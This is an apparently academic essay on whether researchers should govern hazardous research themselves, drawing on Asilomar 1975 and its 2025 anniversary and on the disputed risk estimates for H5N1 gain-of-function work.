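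Goldman's tests work less well for hazardous research than for most subjects. The members of a small field have often trained together and read the same papers, so their agreement may add little evidence. They may all want the research to continue, and Goldman warns that novices have great difficulty detecting a bias that a whole discipline shares. No one can have much of a track record in predicting disasters that have never happened. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman and his successors, doubts that novices can reliably reach a better justified judgement this way.

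The Cumbrian farmers show how far such reasoning can go. Scientists told them that the mix of caesium isotopes on the hills came from Chernobyl, not from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site. Many farmers didn't believe it. They could not check the isotopes, but they knew that the same experts had just been wrong twice, first in saying that the fallout would have no effects and then that the restrictions would soon end. They also remembered the secrecy that followed a reactor fire at the site in 1957. Scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers who blamed Sellafield for all of it were wrong too, but they had good reasons to doubt the experts.

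Practitioners therefore know some things that nobody else knows, but not everything needed to judge a risk. Outsiders can learn part of what practitioners know and can sometimes tell when to distrust them. Outsiders do this best when specialists from different fields are free to disagree in public.

### From the size of a risk to its acceptability

Practitioners might accept all this and still claim the right to make the final decision, by arguing that nobody can separate measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Philosophers have given them a good argument for that premise, known as the problem of inductive risk.

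Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We should demand much more confidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill people.

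If approving a poisonous drug were 99 times as bad as rejecting a harmless one, a chemist who wants to do the least expected harm should approve a drug only if the chance that it is poisonous is below 1 percent. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent. The figure of 99 is a judgement about the value of lives and medicines, so chemical tests cannot determine it.

Rudner's article set off what Wavell calls "a spate of articles". One obvious reply is that scientists can avoid accepting or rejecting anything by reporting that the drug has a 2 percent chance of being poisonous and letting someone else decide what to do. But Douglas points out that researchers also make choices during their work, when they adjust a method, classify a doubtful observation or interpret data, and that readers of the published paper may never learn of them. A toxicologist deciding whether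 a blurred spot on a slide is a tumor can make a chemical look more or less dangerous before anyone calculates a probability. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas traces how several philosophers in the 1950s and 1960s came to doubt that scientists could keep values out even when only testing a theory against evidence.

Philosophers still disagree about how much this proves. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel distinguishes the claim that scientists should keep other values out of genuinely scientific choices from the claim that they can, and asks whether the argument refutes either. But the case for self-governance fails whichever side is right. If scientists can keep values out of their estimates, then the estimates don't determine what risk is acceptable. If they can't, then the estimates already contain judgements about whose losses matter and how much, and training in virology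 or chemistry gives nobody special skill in making those. If such judgements are unavoidable, that is a good reason for other people to examine them early.

The difference between a risk's size and its acceptability is easiest to see when nobody disputes the numbers. Suppose a laboratory proposes ten years of research on a dangerous virus. Anna and Ben agree that the virus has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping during that time and that an escape would kill 100,000 people, so the expected number of deaths is 100. They also agree that the research would save 150 lives on average by improving vaccines.

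Anna would go ahead because, on average, the research saves 50 more people than it kills. Ben would not, because the people who might die live all over the world, nobody has asked them, and many would never receive the vaccine. He also gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance even though the premiums cost more on average than the fires. Anna can answer that the people who would die without the vaccine didn't agree to that either. Both positions are reasonable, and neither more facts about the virus nor knowing which of them is the virologist would settle the disagreement.

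Douglas makes the same point with an everyday example. A driver who speeds through a city to get an injured person to the hospital takes a justified risk, while one who speeds for fun does not, even though pedestrians may face the same danger from both.

Real disputes are seldom this simple, and in influenza research the experts have disagreed about the numbers too. Practitioners also know things relevant to what is acceptable, such as whether a safer method would answer the same question. Douglas notes that researchers sometimes find ways to reduce a risk until it becomes acceptable, as she says they did with gene-splicing. Anyone deciding about Anna and Ben's laboratory should want that advice. But being able to suggest a safer experiment doesn't give someone the right to decide how much danger other people should live with.

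### Acting against one's own interest

Even if a society were willing to leave that decision to researchers, it would still need some assurance that they would stop when stopping was against their own interests. They have sometimes done so. In the 1970s molecular biologists asked one another to put off certain gene-splicing experiments before anyone had shown them to be harmful, and as far as anyone knows they all complied. Polanyi also described how scientists keep one another in line by deciding who gets appointed, which papers appear and whose work deserves funding. A researcher who loses the respect of colleagues can therefore lose a career.

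But colleagues may reward an exciting result more readily than a cautious decision not to pursue it, and they often depend on the same funders. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. This suggests that knowing who paid for a study helps an outsider interpret it. It doesn't prove that the company-funded researchers were dishonest, since companies might have chosen to fund studies of their more promising drugs.

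Scientists also face pressures other than money. Sundaram notes that doctoral students usually depend on the head of their laboratory for equipment, funds and direction, and that a student who worries about a project's consequences may have little power to change it. She adds that many established scientists seem to have concerns about extreme risks that they are uneasy about voicing. A field could therefore fail to act on a danger even if many people in it see the danger.

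Douglas's argument is about what scientists owe to everyone else. After the Second World War, some scientists claimed that knowledge was so valuable that they were exempt from worrying about the consequences of their work. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1947 that artificial limits on the tools or subject matter of science were "unthinkable". Douglas replies that nobody values knowledge above everything else, since nobody would hand over their children for chemical tests, however much scientists might learn.

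Some jobs reduce a person's ordinary duties. A defense lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, but only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Douglas finds no such arrangement in science. Researchers therefore have the same duties as anyone else to avoid recklessness (knowingly taking an unreasonable risk) and negligence (failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed). A landowner who burns off brush in a dry summer is reckless if they know the fire may spread, and negligent if they haven't thought about how to control it.

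Douglas thinks scientists could pass these duties completely to somebody else only by giving up their independence. Research takes unexpected turns, so an overseer who took full responsibility for the consequences would have to follow every stage of a project and have the power to change it. Scientists can therefore keep full autonomy only if they bear full moral responsibility for what they do. In *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (2021), Douglas reports that recent statements of scientists' duties similarly treat responsibility as part of the freedom to do research.

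This is a strong argument about what researchers ought to do. Researchers do sometimes restrain themselves, but the argument gives little reason to count on it. It also implies that a profession doesn't qualify for self-governance if it asks for full autonomy but leaves politicians to worry about the consequences. Even well-meaning researchers can be negligent, since the philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose definitions Douglas uses, counts people as negligent if they weigh a risk conscientiously but judge it badly. And if an accident kills strangers on another continent, blaming the researcher afterwards does nothing for them.

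### The harm that outside control can do

The remaining defense of self-governance is that the alternative is worse. Polanyi compared science to a huge jigsaw puzzle. The fastest way to finish it is to let many helpers work in sight of one another, so that each can respond as soon as another fits a piece. If one person directed all the helpers, the group could achieve no more than that person could alone. Polanyi concluded that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it", and gave the Soviet Union's 25-year suppression of genetics as an example of killing it.

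Polanyi had also watched a milder attempt fail. In 1945 a British funding committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped draw up the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The Royal Society's eventual recommendations included a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned this to Polanyi, who was a professor of chemistry there.

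These are reasons against telling scientists which discoveries to pursue. A rule against doing a certain experiment outside a secure laboratory is different because it leaves researchers free to choose their own problems and rules out only some ways of working on them. Polanyi also excluded from his argument research in industrial and government laboratories, where managers already direct much of the work. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about outside influence seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate.

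Douglas's worry about having an overseer at every stage of a project has similar limits. She accepts that scientists can share part of their responsibility with others, as they do with the boards that review experiments on human subjects. She even suggests that these boards have protected scientists' autonomy in the long run by sparing them more intrusive scrutiny.

Sundaram offers a more modern defense of self-governance. She thinks that much of what steers research is its culture: how supervisors train students, what professional societies expect and which worries colleagues feel able to raise. In her view, people too often overlook this and picture only a choice between leaving scientists alone and controlling them from above. She also argues that the Asilomar conference, which people usually cite as the model of self-governance, was a single meeting and is a poor guide to what self-governance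 can achieve. AI researchers, for instance, have used open letters and ethics committees as well as conferences, and from 2020 a leading AI conference required authors to discuss the wider impact of their work.

Her most interesting example is do-it-yourself biology, in which people experiment outside universities and companies, often in shared community laboratories. In her interviews, Sundaram found laboratories that screened new members, required them to work in pairs or groups and made a code of ethics a condition of joining. Outsiders tend to imagine lone amateurs making germs in garages instead. In 2020 several laboratory leaders and safety experts published a biosafety handbook for community laboratories. An inspector who visits once a year could hardly produce the same habits, and might damage them by making members hide their mistakes.

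However, all of these laboratories are also subject to national biosafety and biosecurity rules, so they show that self-governance can work alongside outside control but provide little evidence of how well it would work alone. Sundaram says that their members want others to see them as responsible, so some of their good behavior is a response to outside suspicion. Interviews are also better evidence of what members intend than of how often they break the rules. And a code of conduct doesn't bind someone who never joins. Sundaram doesn't claim that culture can replace law. She calls for combining many kinds of governance, and she distinguishes being "an authority" on a subject from being "in authority" over it.

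Outside control can do harm when officials try to plan discoveries or supervise every decision. That is a reason to design outside control carefully, but it doesn't show that researchers should face only the limits they set themselves.

### Insiders are necessary, not sufficient

Specialist knowledge is still needed despite these objections. They weaken the premise that only practitioners have it, since practitioners know some things that nobody else does but rarely everything that matters. They refute the premise that measuring a risk qualifies someone to accept it on behalf of others, and without that premise the argument for letting researchers set the limits fails. Even perfectly informed and honest researchers would need some other source of authority to choose between Anna's answer and Ben's.

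The surviving premises support the weaker conclusion that insiders are necessary but not sufficient for judging hazardous research. A government that regulated a field without consulting anyone in it would probably miss some dangers and forbid some harmless work. It should consult insiders alongside specialists in the other parts of the risk, and let people who answer to those who would bear the harm decide what is acceptable. Even this gives researchers considerable power, because they describe the dangers to everyone else and so have the first chance to decide which ones to mention.

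## Asilomar and the narrowing of the question to laboratory safety

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different species. They warned of the risks themselves, put off some of their own experiments and agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975. The US government adopted rules based on theirs, and Congress never replaced them with a law. The biologists owed much of this success to limiting the question to how to keep modified organisms from escaping from laboratories. They set aside what people might deliberately do with the technique.

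### The moratorium of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. He then intended to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object that bacteria escaping from the laboratory might carry genes from a tumor virus into people. Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

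In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) reports that Herbert Boyer told a small meeting of specialists in June 1973 about a much easier method of gene-splicing, which Boyer had developed with Stanley Cohen. Donald Fredrickson had a stake in the story, because he was director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded most American research of this kind, when it issued its first rules on gene-splicing. Boyer and Cohen used an enzyme that left "sticky" ends on the DNA it cut, and these ends would join to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Before the meeting ended, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and to publish their request.

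The Academy turned to Berg, who chose a small committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other cells. For experiments that put animal genes into bacteria, the committee asked only that colleagues think carefully first. It also asked the director of the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

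The letter started a voluntary moratorium, which had no legal force. Berg and colleagues admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to postpone or abandon worthwhile experiments. The signers included Boyer and Cohen, whose method had made the problem urgent. David Baltimore, another signer, set aside polio studies that used the new technique.

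### Who went to Asilomar

Berg drew up the final guest list for the conference. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, explains that the organizers invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, along with experts who could help assess its hazards, and limited attendance so that the discussion would be frank. It gives the attendance as 83 participants from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The journalists had to agree to publish nothing until the conference was over.

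Only four lawyers came to speak about law and policy. One of them, the law professor Roger Dworkin, estimates in his eyewitness account, *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978), that the scientists outnumbered the policy experts by about 35 to one. Another of the four was the husband of Maxine Singer, one of the organizers.

The most vocal opponents of the research stayed away. According to Dworkin, the organizers had invited them, but they may have feared that attending would lend moral authority to a decision they could not prevent. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter instead, asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The group did not believe that molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone". The conference never formally discussed the letter.

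Yet bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists had written the letter themselves, including Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. So some scientists in the field thought the decision should not be left to the field alone.

### What the agenda left out

Baltimore opened the conference by warning the participants that if they could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to. Later that day Harold Green, one of the lawyers, told them that the government would ultimately determine policy. For most of the next three days the scientists showed slides and asked one another technical questions. Dworkin recalls that until the lawyers' session on Wednesday night, the chair ignored questions about public policy or ruled them out of order. He recalls one exception, the repeated remark that it was crucial to avoid outside control.

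The organizers left biological weapons off the agenda. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025) explains that people thought the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning such weapons, had largely dealt with the matter. The treaty took effect a month after the conference, and later revelations showed that some states had violated it.

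The organizers also left out the genetic engineering of human beings, which had been the main public worry about the new biology at the start of the decade. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, attention then moved to accidental releases and to who should regulate the research. But shortly before the conference, Kenneth Quade, a citizen of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to Berg to point out that James Watson and others had urged the public to start discussing the moral and political implications of genetic engineering. The NIH's advisory committee did not agree to consider transferring genes into human patients until 1983, as *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts.

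The participants at Asilomar also did not discuss what the research was for, or whether anyone should do it at all. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who attended, complained the same year that they had given no explicit thought to the research's broader social and ethical implications (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025, a French site that campaigns on genetically modified organisms). The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, wrote that scientists had defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright, who both wrote histories of the controversy, made similar criticisms.

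After these omissions, the remaining questions were how likely a modified organism was to escape and do harm, and how to prevent that. Biologists could plausibly claim to answer these better than a legislature could, but they could not have claimed the same about whether parents should choose their children's genes. The narrow agenda therefore made self-governance much easier to defend, whether or not the organizers meant it to. The organizers also had an innocent reason for keeping it narrow, since 134 scientists and officials were unlikely to settle the ethics of altering human heredity in three and a half days.

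Even on laboratory safety, the molecular biologists lacked some of the knowledge they needed. Many had learned only the rudiments of handling dangerous microbes. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked the members of one expert panel to raise their hands if they had worked with organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they had probably all had too little experience. A French participant, Philippe Kourilsky, later regretted that no ecologists with a global point of view had attended.

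The lawyer Alexander Capron made a more basic objection on the Wednesday night. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that he told the scientists they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a social decision. The narrow agenda had not removed this problem, since the scientists were still about to decide how small the chance of an escape should be before the work could go ahead.

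### Matching the precautions to the risk

Dworkin spoke the same evening and told the scientists that they might have to pay damages if their work injured anyone. This shocked the audience, though lawyers would have found it elementary. He advised the scientists to regulate themselves too much rather than too little if they wanted to avoid outside control. The organizers then stayed up most of the night writing a statement, and several of them told Dworkin the next day that the legal session had strongly influenced it.

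The participants received the statement at 8:30 on Thursday morning and had to finish discussing it by noon. People proposed amendments faster than others could write them down, and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the organizers were railroading the group. Only four or five people voted against the statement in the final show of hands, including Lederberg, Cohen and Watson, who had wanted to end the moratorium without such detailed restrictions.

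The main idea was to match the precautions to the estimated risk. In Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the organizers set out four levels:

- **Minimal risk:** laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, and no eating, drinking or smoking.
- **Low risk:** no sucking up of liquids by mouth, which was then common practice, and safety cabinets for work likely to produce a fine spray.
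- **Moderate risk:** gloves, air pressure low enough to keep air from flowing out of the laboratory, and bacteria or viruses with a much weaker ability to multiply outside it.
- **High risk:** air locks, changes of clothing, showers on the way out, and treatment of air and waste to destroy any organisms.

For example, the minimal precautions were enough for combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature. Experiments with random pieces of mammal or bird DNA required the moderate precautions, because the DNA might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. The statement also asked scientists to keep postponing a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

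The weakened organisms were the conference's most original contribution. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, persuaded many participants that they could design bacteria and viruses that would die outside the laboratory, so that safety would not depend entirely on doors and filters. But Berg and colleagues conceded that little was known about how laboratory bacteria fare in the outside world, and that molecular biologists generally didn't do the experiments needed to find out. They called for joint research with specialists in infection and microbial ecology, and proposed starting with strict precautions and changing them as evidence came in.

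### How the promise became a rule

The day after the conference ended, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The agency issued its own guidelines in June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At the highest level, they also had to test the bacteria by feeding them to animals. Institutions with NIH funding had to set up committees to oversee the work.

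The biologists' claim succeeded partly because they had publicly given something up before anyone forced them to, which gave officials more reason to trust them than a promise to be careful would have. Dworkin thought Asilomar a poor model for the future, but he found it hard to believe that any of the organizers was better off for having raised the alarm. The sacrifice is easy to exaggerate, though. Dworkin describes a two-year moratorium, but only about seven months passed between the letter and the conference, and the pause never covered many gene-splicing experiments. Cernea Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that Cohen and Boyer applied for a patent on their technique in 1974, the year they signed the letter.

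The claim also succeeded because the NIH could enforce what the scientists had agreed. Dworkin thought the basic failing of such a conference was that its participants could not bind anyone. But the NIH paid for the vast majority of American gene-splicing research and could withhold its money from anyone who broke the rules. The result, often described as self-governance, therefore depended on a government agency. Scientists supplied most of the content of the rules, and the agency made them binding on the researchers it funded. It could not enforce them on companies that used their own money, although the guidelines influenced those companies too.

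### The federal bills and the loosening of the rules

Press reports from Asilomar brought the issue to a wider public, and after hearings in 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote the NIH guidelines into local law. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978, Distillations reports. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for breaking the NIH guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an 11-member national commission, with a majority of nonscientists, to license and regulate laboratories.

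Ottinger's proposal would have made rules that scientists had largely written legally binding, while Kennedy's would have given outsiders control. Berg campaigned against both kinds of legislation. He told Congress that attempts to govern the content and methods of research would stifle creativity and discourage young scientists. He was also "unalterably opposed" to a California bill that would have permanently required guidelines at least as strict as the NIH's. The scientists evidently wanted to keep the power to loosen the rules as well as write them.

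None of the federal bills passed. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and the feared accidents did not happen. By February 1978 Berg counted more than 250 studies using the technique with "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". Specialists at a 1977 conference had also concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut microbe. Kennedy eventually withdrew support for his own bill.

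By the end of 1978 the NIH had relaxed its guidelines, particularly for experiments using *E. coli*. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Distillations reports that the NIH made the guidelines optional the following year, but this seems to conflict with Fredrickson, who wrote a decade later that they still governed public and private use of the technique in the United States.

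### Three ways of remembering Asilomar

According to Cernea Clark, the historian Luis Campos finds three competing accounts of the 1975 conference. People remember it as a model of responsible self-governance, a needless disruption of science, or an elitist and self-serving attempt to avoid oversight.

Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, defend the conference as a model. They acknowledge that later events, such as the 2014 incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, seem to show that scientists can't regulate themselves, but they argue that the early history of the NIH guidelines shows that they can. They credit researchers with pausing exciting experiments out of genuine concern for public health, and with an unprecedented openness to other disciplines, the press and the public. The evidence for the pause is good, but the claim of openness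 is somewhat generous. The conference delayed press reports, put off questions about policy and didn't discuss an open letter from its critics, although few scientists before then had invited reporters to watch them argue about the dangers of their own work.

In 1977 Berg wrote to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many of his colleagues, but in later life he was proud of it. "We bungled things," he said. "But we built some sort of edifice." Baltimore thinks things would have gone much worse if the scientists had done nothing.

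Watson became the best-known critic of Asilomar, which he thought had needlessly burdened science. He called himself a "jackass" for signing the 1974 letter, and by 1977 he thought the affair "hopelessly overblown". Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, had worried that the debate would alarm the public and lead to restrictions on all research. The later safety record supports Watson. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, an anniversary article, calls the fears about monstrous microbes greatly overstated. The best evidence for this comes from the years after 1980, when containment was less strict, because an absence of accidents under strict containment might only have meant that the containment worked.

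But the biologists of 1974 did not have that evidence. A doctor who keeps a patient overnight for tests has not made a mistake if the tests come back clear. Fredrickson argues that a fair judge of Asilomar should ignore both the fact that the hazards never appeared and the benefits that came later. By that standard the seven-month pause looks reasonable, though it is harder to say whether all the detailed restrictions that followed were.

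Critics who think the conference was self-serving can quote Berg, who wrote in a passage cited in *Trust in Science* that scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". This fits the remarks about outside control that Dworkin kept hearing. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's main legacy is its approach, in which scientists govern themselves and expect the public to trust them. He thinks this can win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but that it has eventually bred distrust.

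The 16 bills suggest that many legislators did not trust the scientists' arrangements. But the bills lapsed within a few years, and the National Library of Medicine credits the scientists' precautions with calming public fears. Nobody can say how much distrust there would have been if the scientists had kept quiet and a newspaper had discovered the experiments.

The biologists could well have been worried about both the danger and Congress, much as Gieryn would expect, so a wish to avoid regulation does not show that their precautions were insincere. Mertz said that she did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people", and she had nothing to gain from delaying her own research. Dworkin accepted that the organizers had acted in good faith, but he thought the problem remained, because anyone can accuse scientists who write their own rules of protecting themselves,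 and the scientists have no way to prove otherwise.

Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) also provides evidence against the fear that Berg described. It studies the local rules that followed the controversy in the Boston area, which now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and concludes that the rules helped the industry operate and did not hinder research. This history shows that rules adopted by local politicians need not cripple a field, though one region's experience can't show that Kennedy's commission would have been harmless.

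### The anniversary meeting of 2025

Asilomar became a symbol, and AI researchers held their own meeting there in 2017. In February 2025 about 300 people from 25 countries came to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. Campos and the other organizers wanted to respond to criticisms of the 1975 meeting, so they invited social scientists, artists, regulators, business people and Indigenous organizations as well as biologists, and included 60 younger participants. They also put biological weapons on the agenda, along with AI, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms into the environment and the future of biotechnology.

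This time the participants issued no common statement. Over the next three months, groups of them wrote and revised 27 documents that they called "entreaties", and published each one that at least 10 percent of the roughly 300 attendees had endorsed. In 1975 almost everyone had voted for a single set of rules. The 1975 organizers had made agreement easier by leaving out the most divisive subjects, which the later organizers brought back.

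In August 2026 the biotechnologists Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt published an analysis that sorted the entreaties into six groups (regulation, governance, release, data, research and community) and tried to reconcile positions that did not obviously agree. Brigitte Nerlich discussed their analysis in Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* and was more critical. She draws on the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who studied how people use words to perform actions, to argue that the scientists of 1975 made a promise. They committed themselves to certain precautions, and the NIH could turn that commitment into a rule for the whole field. An entreaty is a request for somebody else to act. Its signatories have not bound themselves to anything, so in her view they have given regulators no comparable commitment to adopt.

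Making Science Public is right that the entreaties bind nobody, but a regulator can still act on a request. In 1974 Berg's committee asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and the NIH did so that year. Some of the entreaties are specific enough for an agency to use, such as one that proposes graded levels of access to biological data for AI models, based on laboratory safety levels.

The participants who discussed that idea had a recent example of what happens without enforcement. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of its publication, Rice University reports, a user had restored the missing data and posted the altered model online. In 1975 only a handful of laboratories could do the disputed experiments, and the NIH paid for most of the American ones. Private companies are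 now active throughout biotechnology, as Inf'OGM points out, so even a unanimous promise from the 300 people at Asilomar would not have bound many of those doing the work.

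## Risk estimates made inside and outside the field

The Asilomar statement sorted gene-splicing experiments into four levels of risk without giving a probability for any of them. Forty years later, virologists and their critics calculated the risk of a different kind of research and published each step of their calculations. Their dispute is a good test of whether insiders estimate risk better than outsiders do.

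By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. The natural virus hardly ever passes between people, but it had killed nearly 60 percent of those with confirmed infections. The two teams' work became the best-known example of gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties.

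### The same formula with different inputs

The critics' estimate multiplies four quantities:

expected deaths = laboratory-years × infections per laboratory-year × chance that an infection spreads widely × deaths if it does

A laboratory-year is one laboratory doing the work for one year, so ten laboratories working for a decade make 100 laboratory-years.

Marc Lipsitch is an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby worked at a center for health security. Their 2014 paper, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, took its infection rate from US records of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, which listed four infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. Epidemiological models put the chance of wide spread at 5 to 60 percent. Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent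 of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that between 1 and 60 percent of infected people would die.

With a world population of 7 billion, those inputs give between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths in a pandemic. The published range, 2 million to 1.4 billion, doesn't match those inputs. Each laboratory-year would have a 0.01 to 0.12 percent chance of starting a pandemic and an expected toll of about 1,700 to 1.9 million deaths.

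Lynn Klotz, who works on arms control, and Edward Sylvester, who teaches science journalism, used the same accident records in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (2014). They calculated that ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18 percent chance of at least one escape, based on a 0.2 percent chance per laboratory per year (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 0.18). Lipsitch and Galvani had reached nearly the same figure in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014).

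Klotz and Sylvester, who were outside the field, had a much higher worst case. They borrowed an escape rate of 2.4 percent a year from a government assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, which raised the chance of an escape to 91 percent. They multiplied this by a 30 percent chance that an escape would cause a pandemic and got 27 percent. The borrowed rate is questionable because it was for foot-and-mouth disease, a livestock infection. They also made an arithmetic mistake that lowered their estimate. That rate implies more than two escapes on average, each of which could start a pandemic, so the risk under their assumptions is about 51 percent.

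In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier replied in January 2015 that these estimates ignored the precautions in his laboratory. Its staff worked in pairs with animals and handled the virus only inside airtight cabinets. They were vaccinated against H5N1, took antiviral drugs after any possible exposure and went into quarantine. Adjusting for these precautions, he concluded that a laboratory with ten workers would have an infection that spread to someone else less than once every 33 billion years. He called this risk "negligible", since the Earth is about 5 billion years old.

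### Where the gap comes from

Fouchier's figure is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The difference comes from eight changes to their calculation:

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by about | Knowledge needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only infections with viruses, of which the records showed none | 4 | Accident records and statistics |
| Counting by worker instead of by laboratory | 3.4 | Accident records |
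| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | Engineering and studies of human error |
| Vaccinating the staff | 2.9 | Vaccine trials, and virology to test the match |
| Giving antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Drug trials, and virology to test for resistance |
| Less virus shed by a vaccinated and treated worker | 100 | Clinical studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Epidemiology and accident records |
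| Weaker spread of a ferret-adapted virus among people | 2 | Virology |

Only the last change, which is also the smallest, requires mainly virology to check. The three largest factors depend mostly on how people and equipment behave and on how much virus a treated patient sheds. Fouchier's specialist knowledge did matter elsewhere. His laboratory had measured its workers' antibodies and tested whether the drugs worked against its viruses, and an outsider would have had trouble doing either.

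The records showed no viral infections, which Fouchier treated as a rate below 1 in 2,044 laboratory-years, but the evidence didn't support a limit that low. His critics Lipsitch and Inglesby answered in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015) that when nobody has seen an event in *n* laboratory-years, the rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, because at that rate there would be about a 5 percent chance (e⁻³) of seeing no cases. With 2,044 laboratory-years, the upper limit is 0.15 percent a year, close to the 0.2 percent they had started with. The true limit is higher, because an unknown share of those laboratories weren't working with viruses.

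They also objected to the factor of 10 for the cabinets, training and other precautions, which Fouchier admitted was an assumption. They agreed that the precautions deserved some credit, but said impartial assessors should decide how much. The factors for vaccines and drugs partly counted the same protection twice, since many of the workers in the accident records had already received vaccines and prompt treatment. They estimated from clinical studies that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times.

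Quarantine works only if somebody notices the exposure. In most laboratory infections, investigators never found a direct cause. In three incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of high containment because they believed it was harmless or didn't know what it contained. Vaccinating and quarantining staff at the laboratory that sent the material would not have protected people at the laboratory that received it.

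Fouchier also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. Yet supporters had justified the research by saying that ferret experiments could show which viruses might start a human pandemic, and Fouchier had earlier called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the new account seemed designed to make the risk look smaller. Gieryn found something similar in Tyndall, who described science differently to churchmen and engineers. However, Fouchier's two positions are compatible if ferret experiments show how transmission works in general but not how well a particular strain would spread among people.

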